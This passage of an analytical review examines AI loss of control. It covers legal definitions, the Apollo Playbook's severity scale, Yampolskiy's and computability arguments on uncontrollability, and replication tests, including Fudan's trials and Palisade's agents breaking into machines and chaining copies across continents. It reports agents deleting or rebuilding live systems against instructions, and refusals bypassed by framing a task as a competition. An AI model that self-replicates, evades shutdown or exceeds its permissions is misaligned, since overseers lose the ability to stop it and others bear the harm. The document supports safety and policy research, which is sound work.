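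This definition combines a failure of oversight with its consequences. Because it includes "potentially", responders can act before the worst has happened, which matters because containment may fail once a system has gained control of significant resources. In the database case, oversight failed for a few minutes and the result was unintended. But losing a list of orders that a backup can replace is not potentially catastrophic, so this is not a loss of control as Somani and colleagues define it.

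The definition does not specify how great the potential has to be. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on which warning signs are best. They recommend that governments work with developers to agree on a definition and detection criteria. Until then, officials have to judge during an incident whether it could become a catastrophe.

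### Early signs or clear thresholds

Small changes to the database case change the answers.

| Change to the case | European code and UN panel | Senate bill | SB 53 | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A permission setting blocks the deletion | No: people constrained the agent, though its command is a warning | Yes: it acted against an instruction | No | No: oversight held |
| The agent runs for a day because nobody can stop it; nobody is hurt | Yes, if losing one ability is enough | Yes | No, unless it deceived its developer and showed increased catastrophic risk | Only if it could have caused a catastrophe |
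| The database belongs to a hospital, and a patient dies | Still depends on reliability, but the code's ten-day reporting deadline applies | Yes | Yes, if this was "loss of control" of a frontier model | Unclear: one death may not be catastrophic |

The main argument for broad wording is that it lets regulators learn about an agent while the damage is still small or absent, rather than after it has hurt someone. The first two rows are examples. The Senate bill covers both cases, and an investigator can usually confirm them from records.

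Under a broad definition, ordinary software failures also count as loss of control. If agents carried out a million tasks a day and disobeyed an instruction in one of every 1,000, there would be 1,000 loss-of-control scenarios a day, and the regulator would need another test to find the few that matter. The total could also rise because people were using agents more, even if each agent had become more obedient.

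The UN panel draws a distinction that could serve as such a test, in a passage of its brief quoted by Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Making an AI system more competent often helps when it makes a mistake because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, but can make matters worse when its actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what the user wants. If the coding agent confused two databases, clearer labels should prevent another deletion, but if it deleted the database because that was the quickest way to finish its task, a more capable version might also get around the new labels. However, a single log may be consistent with both explanations, and the panel's definition of loss of control doesn't require choosing between them.

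Harm thresholds reduce the number of reports, so officials are not swamped with minor faults. Developers know roughly what they have to report, and the facts are easier to establish because hospitals record injuries and insurers estimate damage. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But harm is an imperfect measure of control, because a model can do great damage while following instructions, and a model that can't be controlled may do none. It is also difficult to show that loss of control caused an injury when the law doesn't define loss of control.

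The greater drawback is that the threshold may be reached too late. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

A law can avoid part of this trade-off by using different triggers for different duties. The European code, for example, makes self-exfiltration reportable even without an injury, but leaves near misses for developers to analyse. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has asked the state to move in the same direction by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" would include cases before the damage is done, and the reference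 to security would exclude most ordinary bugs. The proposal would also exclude the agent that deleted the database, because that agent was already in commercial use and had not broken into anything.

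## Degrees of loss of control and full uncontrollability

The official texts mostly classify an event as either a loss of control or not. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) instead sorts events into three degrees. A *Deviation* does some harm but is easy to contain. *Bounded LoC* (loss of control) does great harm, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict LoC* is permanent and as severe as possible, and the paper's main example is human extinction.

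Full uncontrollability is the separate claim that people could never fully control a sufficiently advanced AI. It concerns what is possible, whereas the three degrees describe how much harm an event does, so it is not simply the top of the same scale. Researchers have offered proofs of the claim, but these establish less than their titles suggest.

### From 130 works to 12 prices

Stix and colleagues looked for a shared definition of loss of control in writing about AI and in other safety-critical industries, and found none. In car safety, the term can mean that the vehicle turns away from the driver's intended path, while in nuclear regulation it can mean losing a piece of radioactive material. The researchers therefore turned to *scenarios*, accounts of how an AI system might cause a particular bad outcome.

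They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments. They counted a passage as a scenario if it explained, through a story or a detailed argument, how the outcome would come about. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, which came from the European code, the U.S. Senate bill, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. Of these, 12 described an outcome concrete enough for the authors to estimate its cost in dollars, and half of those 12 came from two works.

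Stix and colleagues wanted to place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. *Severity* is how many people an event harms, and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI from doing more and stopping whatever it has already set going. If an AI releases a virus, for example, switching off the AI does not stop the virus from spreading. Interrupting the harm does not require repairing it, and they compare it to halting a row of dominoes as they fall, without standing the fallen ones up again.

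They measured both by economic cost. Where possible, they took the cost from existing research on a similar disaster, and otherwise they made a rough estimate. For a scenario in which AI systems that run the electricity grid cause widespread blackouts, they assumed that 5–15% of demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months. That is about 82 to 246 million megawatt-hours, and they assumed each would cost $10,000 to $15,000. They used the midpoint of the resulting range, $0.82 trillion to $3.69 trillion.

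### How the score works

The costs run from a few billion dollars to hundreds of trillions, so the scale is logarithmic. A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, slightly more than the authors' price for human extinction, scores 100. The formula is:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The denominator is about 14.74. The logarithm of $1.4 billion is about 9.15, so that cost scores about 62. The logarithm of $30 billion is about 10.48, so it scores about 71. Every tenfold increase in cost adds 6.8 points.

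The threshold between Deviation and Bounded LoC is $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues based it on a 2011 assessment by the U.S. Department of Homeland Security of how costly an event had to be to matter nationally. The department's threshold for a cyberattack on data was $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI hacks financial systems and bribes people with the money | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
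| An email assistant makes its users more anxious | $6.32 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| Grid-management AIs cause blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| Military AIs start a conflict between the U.S. and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| A security AI locks administrators out of vital systems | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| An AI helps terrorists to make and release bioweapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
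| People have to shut down an automated production network | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| An AI releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Humanity becomes extinct (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

A footnote in the *Playbook* gives $30 billion as the bottom of the range, but the appendix prices two scenarios at $3 billion and $6.32 billion. These lower figures weaken the inference Stix and colleagues draw from the plot, that the term "loss of control" does not cover events below the national threshold. The cheapest scenario costs only about twice as much as the threshold, not 20 times as much as the footnote implies, so the gap looks less like a real pattern. The $6.32 billion estimate for the email scenario also assumes that an extra 1% of American adults would develop an anxiety disorder. With an extra 0.2%, the cost would be $1.26 billion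 a year and the scenario would be a Deviation.

The sample is also a poor guide to how people use the term, because most of the works never mention it. They are works about the implications of future AI progress, whose writers have little reason to describe a small mishap in detail. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) does apply the term to small mishaps. It counts a loss of control whenever an agent takes an action its operator did not authorise, the action changes something outside the agent, and no safeguard interrupts the change.

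An unauthorised purchase of $30, which would score 10, meets this definition. Stix and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user told OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option and it bought something without asking. They class this as a Deviation, one of their three degrees, but do not consider it a true loss of control. For most of the *Playbook*, "LoC" means only the other two degrees.

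The border could also have been lower. The Department of Homeland Security set the threshold for a national-level event at $100 million, which scores 54, for floods, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues chose the department's highest threshold and applied it to every kind of event. If an AI did $500 million of damage to a power grid, the damage would therefore be a Deviation on their scale, even though the department would treat a cyberattack that did the same damage as a national-level event.

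The scale usefully tolerates rough estimates. The paper's range for the security AI, based on the damage from two hurricanes, is $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. This twentyfold uncertainty moves the score by only nine points, and the scenario is Bounded LoC either way. The drawback of this tolerance is that Bounded LoC is very broad. Its upper limit is almost 400,000 times its lower limit, so the same label covers a $3 billion theft and a pandemic that kills at least a quarter of the world's population.

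### One measurement on two axes

Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate to score a scenario's severity and its persistence, so every point on their plot lies on the diagonal. The plot therefore cannot show whether severe events tend to be persistent.

The paper defends this by pointing out that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. It considers severity and persistence "quasi-equivalent" for the scenarios it plots. But many things besides duration raise costs, and a high cost does not show that an event was hard to interrupt.

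For example, in their own estimates, the email assistant scores 66 for persistence and the blackouts score 84, even though the email assistant does harm for years before everyone notices and the blackouts are assumed to last three months. One reason is that the email estimate covers only one year. Similarly, the shutdown of the production network leads to "decades of economic dislocation", but its price is based on the first three years of the Great Depression. Both estimates leave out most of the duration that persistence is meant to reflect.

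The method also misclassifies events that are persistent but mild, or severe but brief. Harmless copies of a model on machines that nobody can find are a loss of control under the Safety Report's 2025 definition, but the dollar method scores them low on both axes and classifies them as a Deviation, the category for events that are easy to contain. If a trading agent lost $2 billion in an afternoon before an engineer switched it off, the method would classify the event as Bounded LoC, the category for events that are difficult to contain, even though one person contained it quickly.

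Barrett and colleagues report that some researchers treat loss of control as a harm in itself, like death or financial loss, while others count only its consequences. A dollar scale follows the second approach, so it measures what a loss of control costs but gives little indication of how much control people have lost.

Stix and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that cost may not be the perfect proxy and that none of their boundaries is exact. Their first open question concerns scenarios in which severity and persistence diverge. Apollo Research calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp" and presents it mainly as a vocabulary for policymakers. This is a fair defence of the three labels, which officials can use without the plot. Stix and colleagues also suggest measuring health or wellbeing instead of dollars, but that would improve only the severity axis. Persistence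 needs its own unit, such as the time people take to stop the harm once they start trying.

### Permanent loss without extinction

The threshold for Strict LoC is *existential catastrophe*, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This is broader than extinction, but all four Strict scenarios use the estimated cost of extinction. That cost is the average of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and an older estimate of $600 trillion that values a human life at $50,000.

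Two of the four scenarios are about *disempowerment*, in which humanity permanently loses the ability to determine its own future. Leonard Dung, who wrote one of them, considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the other, calls extinction one salient route to it.

If AI systems permanently took over every important decision but kept people alive, healthy and richer than before, the loss of control would be almost total. Yet the dollar cost would be zero or negative, and the formula could not score it because only positive numbers have logarithms. Bounded LoC does not fit because the loss is permanent, and Deviation does not fit because nobody can reverse it. The case could count as Strict LoC only if severity included losing the power to decide, which a dollar measure based on wealth and deaths leaves out.

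Stix and colleagues excluded disempowerment from the *Playbook* because it is so uncertain, and they ask how future researchers should quantify it when it does not lead to extinction. They warn that extinction may be over-represented in their sample because it is unusually easy to quantify. Until researchers can quantify disempowerment without extinction, the scale has no clear place for the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

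### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. It distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to the command "Please stop the car!"

- Under *explicit control*, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under *implicit control*, it stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder.
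- Under *aligned control*, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and stops at the next rest area.
- Under *delegated control*, it does not wait for a command, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

With each successive type of control on the list, the car relies less on the passenger's words and more on its own judgement. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit control or aligned control (which they call "intention-based"). They leave out explicit control because literal obedience can be dangerous, and delegated control because the system no longer follows human commands. By their definition, control has been lost when the car stops abruptly in the fast lane, even though it did exactly what the passenger said.

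Yampolskiy claims that none of the four kinds of control can provide both safety and control with 100% certainty. He argues against explicit control with a paradox in which someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has not followed the order, so either way it fails to follow an order.

This proves that no system can follow every order that people can put into words. The same is true of a soldier or a very simple robot, so the result does not depend on intelligence. It also does not show that a system will ever ignore the order "Stop". Nobody can express the paradox using a control panel that has only stop, pause and report buttons, and the system might obey all three every time. The order to ignore all later requests, which the Safety Report considers, is more dangerous because a system can follow it. A developer could try to prevent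 this by making the stop command impossible to cancel.

Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by considering a superintelligent AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He argues that people are neither safe nor in control if the AI's values differ from theirs, and that the AI would not be a very useful adviser if its values are the same. But an adviser can share its client's values and still know more about how to achieve them, as a good doctor does. Yampolskiy also says that people who let an AI decide everything are not in control, even if they like the results. This claim is more defensible, because it is almost true by definition.

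Yampolskiy gives no separate proof for implicit and aligned control, which he treats as mixtures of the two extremes that trade safety against control. Most practical proposals fall into these two categories. He accepts that such a system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

Much therefore depends on the standard of 100%. Yampolskiy supports it with results from other fields, including one about regulators that respond to errors. A thermostat, for example, responds only after the temperature has dropped, so it cannot keep a room's temperature perfectly constant, though it still heats a house well enough. He replies that partial safety is worthless when the danger is existential. This is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and it does not follow from any of the theorems.

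He also limits his analysis to the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He agrees that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and that losing control would not necessarily be an existential disaster. Anyone applying his conclusion to a particular system would first have to show that it resembles the worst case.

### The argument from computability

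*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) relies on Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the *halting problem* for every case. The problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker, a program that always finishes and correctly says whether any other program would harm people. Take any program T and build a new program with two steps:

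1. Run T in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone.
2. If T stops, do something harmful.

The new program does harm if and only if T stops. The harm checker could therefore reveal whether T stops, and since T can be any program, it would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a program from acting when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program an ordinary computer can. It follows that no general procedure can contain every possible superintelligence in this sense.

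The proof shows that no single checker is right about every program, but for any particular program and input, some checker is right. The answer is either yes or no, so a checker that always answers yes or one that always answers no must be correct in that case, though both are useless in general. The difficulty is knowing which one is correct. There may be particular programs that mathematicians cannot settle with their accepted methods of proof, but the theorem gives no reason to think that any given AI is one of them.

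A problem that is unsolvable in general can still be solved completely for a particular set of programs, as an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues in 2016 has since shown. Among all very simple programs of a given size, a *busy beaver* is the one that does the most before it stops. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 cases were still unresolved for programs with five internal states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the question by deciding whether each of 181,385,789 programs stops. The longest-running program that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. However, this was the first new result of its kind in over 40 years, even though the programs are far simpler than any modern AI.

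Containment also becomes easier if it is allowed to block some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues require it to let every harmless program act, but the theorem does not rule out a more cautious guard that allows only programs it can prove safe. The main problem with such a guard is that it might block almost everything useful.

A guard can also act while a program is running. For the program in the proof, the guard could let T run and then refuse the harmful step, without knowing in advance whether T would stop. This is easy in the proof, where the harm is a single labelled instruction, but much harder when the action is sending an email or changing code.

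*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argues that developers do not have to build arbitrary AIs. They could start with a finite set of operations proved to be aligned and use them to construct an unlimited number of AIs that are also provably aligned. The paper also proposes requiring every AI to reach an end state after a finite number of steps. A time limit removes the halting problem, but a program can still do a lot of harm before it stops. No one has yet built a system like a modern language model from operations proved to be aligned.

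Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply. Engineers can already prove that some programs are correct, for instance in train scheduling, but only by restricting the programs and their inputs. A superintelligence that could help with epidemics or poverty, they argue, would have to work without those restrictions. This is their best argument, but it is a claim about engineering that computability theory does not prove. They acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without any proof of safety and are confident in them for practical purposes, and that the theory cannot settle whether people could be as confident in a superintelligence. The theorem therefore does not show whether a particular AI is controllable.

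### Kept or lost, or lost by degrees

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) reports that early work on AI safety, such as Stuart Russell's, mainly treated loss of control as a threshold. In this view, a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not, and if it does not, humanity's existence is at risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a similar approach. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, he examined ways to limit what a superintelligence can do or wants to do, and argued that if it had even a minimal channel of communication, its confinement could not be fully guaranteed.

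The main argument for a threshold starts from the coffee robot's incentive to avoid being switched off. If a capable system with the wrong goals could prevent people from correcting it, each success would make the next correction harder, and partial control would soon become no control. Experience with earlier failures could then be misleading, because it would all come from systems people could still correct. Yampolskiy similarly warns that people may have several attempts at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest.

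A threshold can exist even if the factors that determine it vary gradually. In the earlier example of a copied model, the threshold was a shutdown rate of 20% of the running copies each day. Starting from 1,000 copies, a rate of 21% would leave about ten after a year, while a rate of 19% would leave about 93,000.

On the graded view, people can lose some control over a system and keep the rest. They may be able to stop it but not direct it, or lose control of only one part. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of the Titanic, whose captain lost control of the ship and then died, while the consequences for others on board varied. It concludes that one has to specify who lost control, of what system, and which of their goals this affected.

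The graded view also helps people decide how to respond. Bollinger and colleagues point out that a chatbot that gets around a safety rule and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown are both technically losses of control, but need different responses. They describe an Amazon Web Services agent that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A scheme that recorded only whether humanity had lost control would miss this incident. The Institute for Security and Technology uses graded warning levels for the same reason. Degrees are also useful for describing slow disempowerment, since there may be no particular day on which people lose control.

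Events need not move up the scale one step at a time, and Stix and colleagues do not claim that they will. They leave open which Deviations are warnings of something worse, and they say it may be hard to identify the moment when people lost control. Their *Playbook* also includes a threshold called the *state of vulnerability*, in which an AI has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause Bounded or Strict LoC as soon as something goes wrong. Safeguards might hold off LoC in this state, but they think it is very likely to happen eventually because nobody can guarantee that nothing will ever go wrong.

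A risk above zero is not enough to support that conclusion. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for 500 years is less than 1%. But if it starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of avoiding disaster forever is about 98%. The long-term chance of avoiding disaster therefore depends on whether people can keep reducing the risk as AI systems become more capable.

The graded view better describes failures like the Amazon outage, which people can repair and which differ mainly in how much effort the repair takes. The threshold view is a prediction about more capable systems, and it depends on how a failure affects people's control over the system. Normally people fix the fault, tighten the agent's permissions and end up with more control than before. Beyond the threshold, if there is one, a failure leaves the system with more access or a better understanding of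 its overseers, which makes the next recovery harder. Organisations could look for this by recording how much effort each recovery takes. If similar failures became steadily harder to repair, that would be a reason to think a threshold was close, although a series of easy recoveries would not rule one out.

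## Self-exfiltration and autonomous replication

When an agent fails, its operator usually knows which machine it is running on and can stop it there. This may no longer be true if the agent has copied itself elsewhere. In *self-exfiltration*, a model copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control. In *autonomous replication*, a system sets up working copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. Either can happen without the other, since exfiltrated weights may never be run, and a model whose developer has published its weights can replicate without self-exfiltration.

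Replication matters to the Safety Report's definition because copies on machines that nobody has located leave no clear path to regaining control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the worst case as a self-sustaining population of agents that outlives the task it was deployed for and that no party can shut down everywhere. An organisation that deploys agents can prepare by capping the number of copies, the hardware they use and their total spending, but it can enforce those caps only on machines and accounts it controls.

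Researchers do not agree on what counts as replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete working copy on other machines, including the weights, the surrounding code and the software needed to run them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes self-replication as models copying themselves without explicit prompting. Most tests prompt the model to replicate, so they measure its ability to do so, not its tendency to do so unprompted.

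### How RepliBench divides the problem

The institute published RepliBench, a set of standard tests, in April 2025. It contains 20 families of tasks in four domains:

- *Obtaining resources.* The model needs money and computing power. The tasks include passing the identity checks required for financial services and buying time on a cloud provider's machines.
- *Obtaining the weights.* The model has to get a copy of the weights out of wherever they are stored.
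- *Replicating onto hardware.* It has to install the copy on another machine and get it working.
- *Persisting.* It has to keep its access to that machine.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best early results. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. The score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model can score above 50% while rarely succeeding on a single attempt. A 7% success rate per attempt gives about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten.

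Later figures use a stricter measure, the average success rate over ten attempts. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on the same 11.

The five top-scoring models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set up copies of themselves and to keep their access to a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud hardware. Both findings could be true, since a good average score for obtaining resources can hide one task that models usually fail.

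The tasks are also simplified. In the real world, a system would have to complete several of them in sequence undetected, and the UK AI Security Institute judged models unlikely to succeed at that. But the institute warns that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot retrain them for a task and does not always build them a specialised harness.

### The "red line" at Fudan University

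Four months before RepliBench came out, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B could already replicate themselves from start to finish. International statements on AI safety often list self-replication as a red line, one of a few things that AI systems should never be able to do. The researchers told each model to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five, and neither ever refused.

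With only ten trials, Llama's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The failures show that the models were not especially skilled. In three trials, Llama could not work out how to replicate, and sometimes it started a dummy program and treated it as the copy's model. In another failed trial, the agent identified a possible conflict between two programs and ended the one running its own model, shutting itself down.

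In March 2025, a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025), tested 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate. The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

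These results seem to contradict those of OpenAI and Google, which had found that their stronger models could do only a few of the key tasks involved in replication. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to their harness, which made the model plan three steps ahead and state what it still lacked. They also criticize the companies for publishing too little about their harnesses for anyone to repeat the tests. The harness may explain part of the difference in results, but the tasks differed far more than the harnesses did.

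The Fudan researchers define replication as making a copy on a device the system already "has access to". In the 2024 trials, the agent started in the folder that held its own code and weights, on a machine with eight powerful processors. It did not have to earn money, prove its identity or get past any security. Pan and colleagues had a sound reason for using a model with public weights. If an agent built on one of OpenAI's models copied its own code, the copy would still send its requests to OpenAI and would stop working when OpenAI switched the model off. But this choice meant the trials did not test whether an agent could steal guarded weights.

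The Fudan task was harder than RepliBench in one respect, because the agent had to complete every step in a single run. The findings are therefore compatible. By early 2025, some models could copy files they could already access and run the copies, but even stronger models could not reliably obtain resources they had not been given.

The replications that Pan and colleagues reported as successes in 2024 would not meet the definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, because each copy ran on the same machine as the original, and turning off that machine would have stopped both. They had first made copies between two machines on a local network, but moved to a single isolated machine for safety.

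### Why good scores on the parts are not enough

Suppose, using invented numbers, that replication takes five steps and an agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the agent completes all five in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of its attempts, although its average score across the steps is 80%. The average can be even more misleading if one step is much harder than the others. With success rates of 95% on four steps and 5% on the other, the average is 77%, but the agent completes all five steps only about 4% of the time.

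Retries raise the agent's chance of finishing. If it can try each step twice and nobody reacts to the failures, it passes a step with probability 1 − 0.2² = 96%, and the whole chain with probability 0.96⁵, or about 82%. If each failure has a 50% chance of alerting someone who stops the agent, its chance of passing a step is 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 88%, and its chance of finishing is about 53%. If every failure led to its being stopped, its chance of finishing would be 33%, the same as without retries.

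In practice, the steps are not fully independent. An agent that loses track of its plan may fail several in a row, and one that is good at diagnosing faults will do better at all of them. Testers can run the whole chain instead of guessing how the steps are related.

### The whole task in 2026

Uuk and colleagues' audit rated the evidence on replication as speculative. After the period it covered, Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade Research tested replication. They told an agent to break into a second machine through a simple security flaw, copy a model and its harness there, and start both. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

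| Test | Hardware for the copy | Weights | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | The model has to obtain it | The model has to obtain them | Separate tasks |
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Provided | Public, in the agent's own folder | One run |
| Air and colleagues | A weakly defended machine that the agent has to break into | Public, on the agent's own machine | One run |

Newer models did much better than their predecessors.

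| Model | Released | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

Leaving out refusals is right for measuring capability, since a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. Refusals offered only weak protection here. Alibaba's Qwen models often refused the task as unauthorised access, but the researchers could get round this by presenting it as a competition or a safety test. Developers have released stronger models since March 2026, so the table does not show an upper limit.

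Claude Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 mostly in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4.5 got into the target in every run it did not refuse, and in 26 of 37 it started the software meant to run the copy, but the copy answered requests in only six. With Opus 4.6, the copy answered requests in 29 of the 34 runs that reached that step. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had identified setting up copies as one of several weak areas, and Opus 4.6 largely overcame it on this easy version of the task.

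The results for Qwen3.5-122B illustrate the chain calculation. Excluding refusals, nine of 47 runs (19%) produced a working copy. Air and colleagues recorded nine steps after the start, and on average 85% of the runs that reached a step completed it. The step with the lowest success rate was starting a second agent to do the copying, which worked half the time. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller and newer model that runs on a single data-centre processor, produced a working copy in 33% of runs.

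The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install another developer's model on a machine it has broken into. The experiment did not test whether Opus 4.6 could steal its own weights from Anthropic. An agent may not need to do so, because the Qwen copy would keep running even if Anthropic cut off the agent. That copy would be weaker than the agent that installed it, but it could still be a general-purpose system outside anyone's control.

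The Qwen models did copy their own weights, and Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. This single chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but not how often it would succeed. In separate trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, with a different target for each. Multiplying these rates gives about one chance in 1,000 of completing all three copies without a retry.

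This was not a loss of control, even though the copies ran on three continents, because the researchers had rented all four machines, knew where each one was, and ended the experiment when they chose.

The targets were also much easier than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The prompt named the target, which already had suitable processors and enough disk space (about 119 gigabytes for the largest model). Few machines on the internet have such hardware, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones an agent can both reach and break into is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents did break into a real company, Hugging Face, that summer, but to replicate, an agent must also copy itself to the new machine and run there.

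### What a population would need to survive

A copy of an AI system is more dangerous if it can keep running than if its owner switches it off after an hour. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, calls this larger danger *rogue replication*, which it defines as AI systems being able to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to keep people from shutting them down. METR introduced this threat model in 2024 and treats rogue replication as one of two main precursors to an AI takeover, along with AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

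A population has to pay for its hardware or steal it. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting enough hardware at $5 to $8 an hour for Qwen3.5-122B and $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller Qwen models. To cover the rent for a 30-day month, each copy of Qwen3.5-122B would have to earn $3,600 to $5,760, and each copy of a smaller model $720 to $1,440. Each copy would also need an account that the cloud provider accepts. Stealing a machine avoids the rent, but the owner may notice that the machine has become slow.

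A population of copies can sustain itself only if each copy produces at least one more, on average, before somebody shuts it down. That takes a little over five attempts if 19% succeed, and about 17 if 6% succeed. Each attempt lasts 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could make that many within a day if it had enough targets. Companies typically take much longer to find an intruder, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days.

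Extrapolating far from these speeds would be wrong. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one copy would become more than 1,000 in ten hours, but the copies would run out of suitable machines long before ten days. Growth would then depend on how quickly they could find or rent new ones.

Investigators can speed up the search for copies by looking for the heavy network traffic from copying a large model and the unusually high processor use from running it. However, both are common at companies that work with AI. The agents in the experiment also used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, so investigators could not look for one fixed pattern the way they might with an ordinary computer worm.

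METR considered whether agents could survive under such pressure when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. The model had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. Extrapolating the trend aggressively, METR estimated that by April 2026 OpenAI's models would complete tasks of at most about 13 and a half hours at the same success rate. It considered even 20 hours too little for rogue replication, because agents would have to carry out far more complex tasks while fraud investigators and police tried to stop them. It also noted that agents able to solve hour-long programming problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR concluded that rogue replication was very unlikely over that six-month period if the trend held. The period has since ended, and the estimate covered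 only OpenAI's models.

People control the supply of hardware, which is a serious obstacle to autonomous replication, and one could object that METR's threat model therefore exaggerates the danger. A leading company's model may need more memory than one ordinary rented server has, so its copies would have to obtain and coordinate several machines. Cloud companies could also demand proof of identity and close suspicious accounts. However, an agent could use a smaller model, as in the Palisade experiment, and could rent suitable machines from whichever company checks identity least carefully. The objection is strongest for copies of the most capable models, which could also do the most harm.

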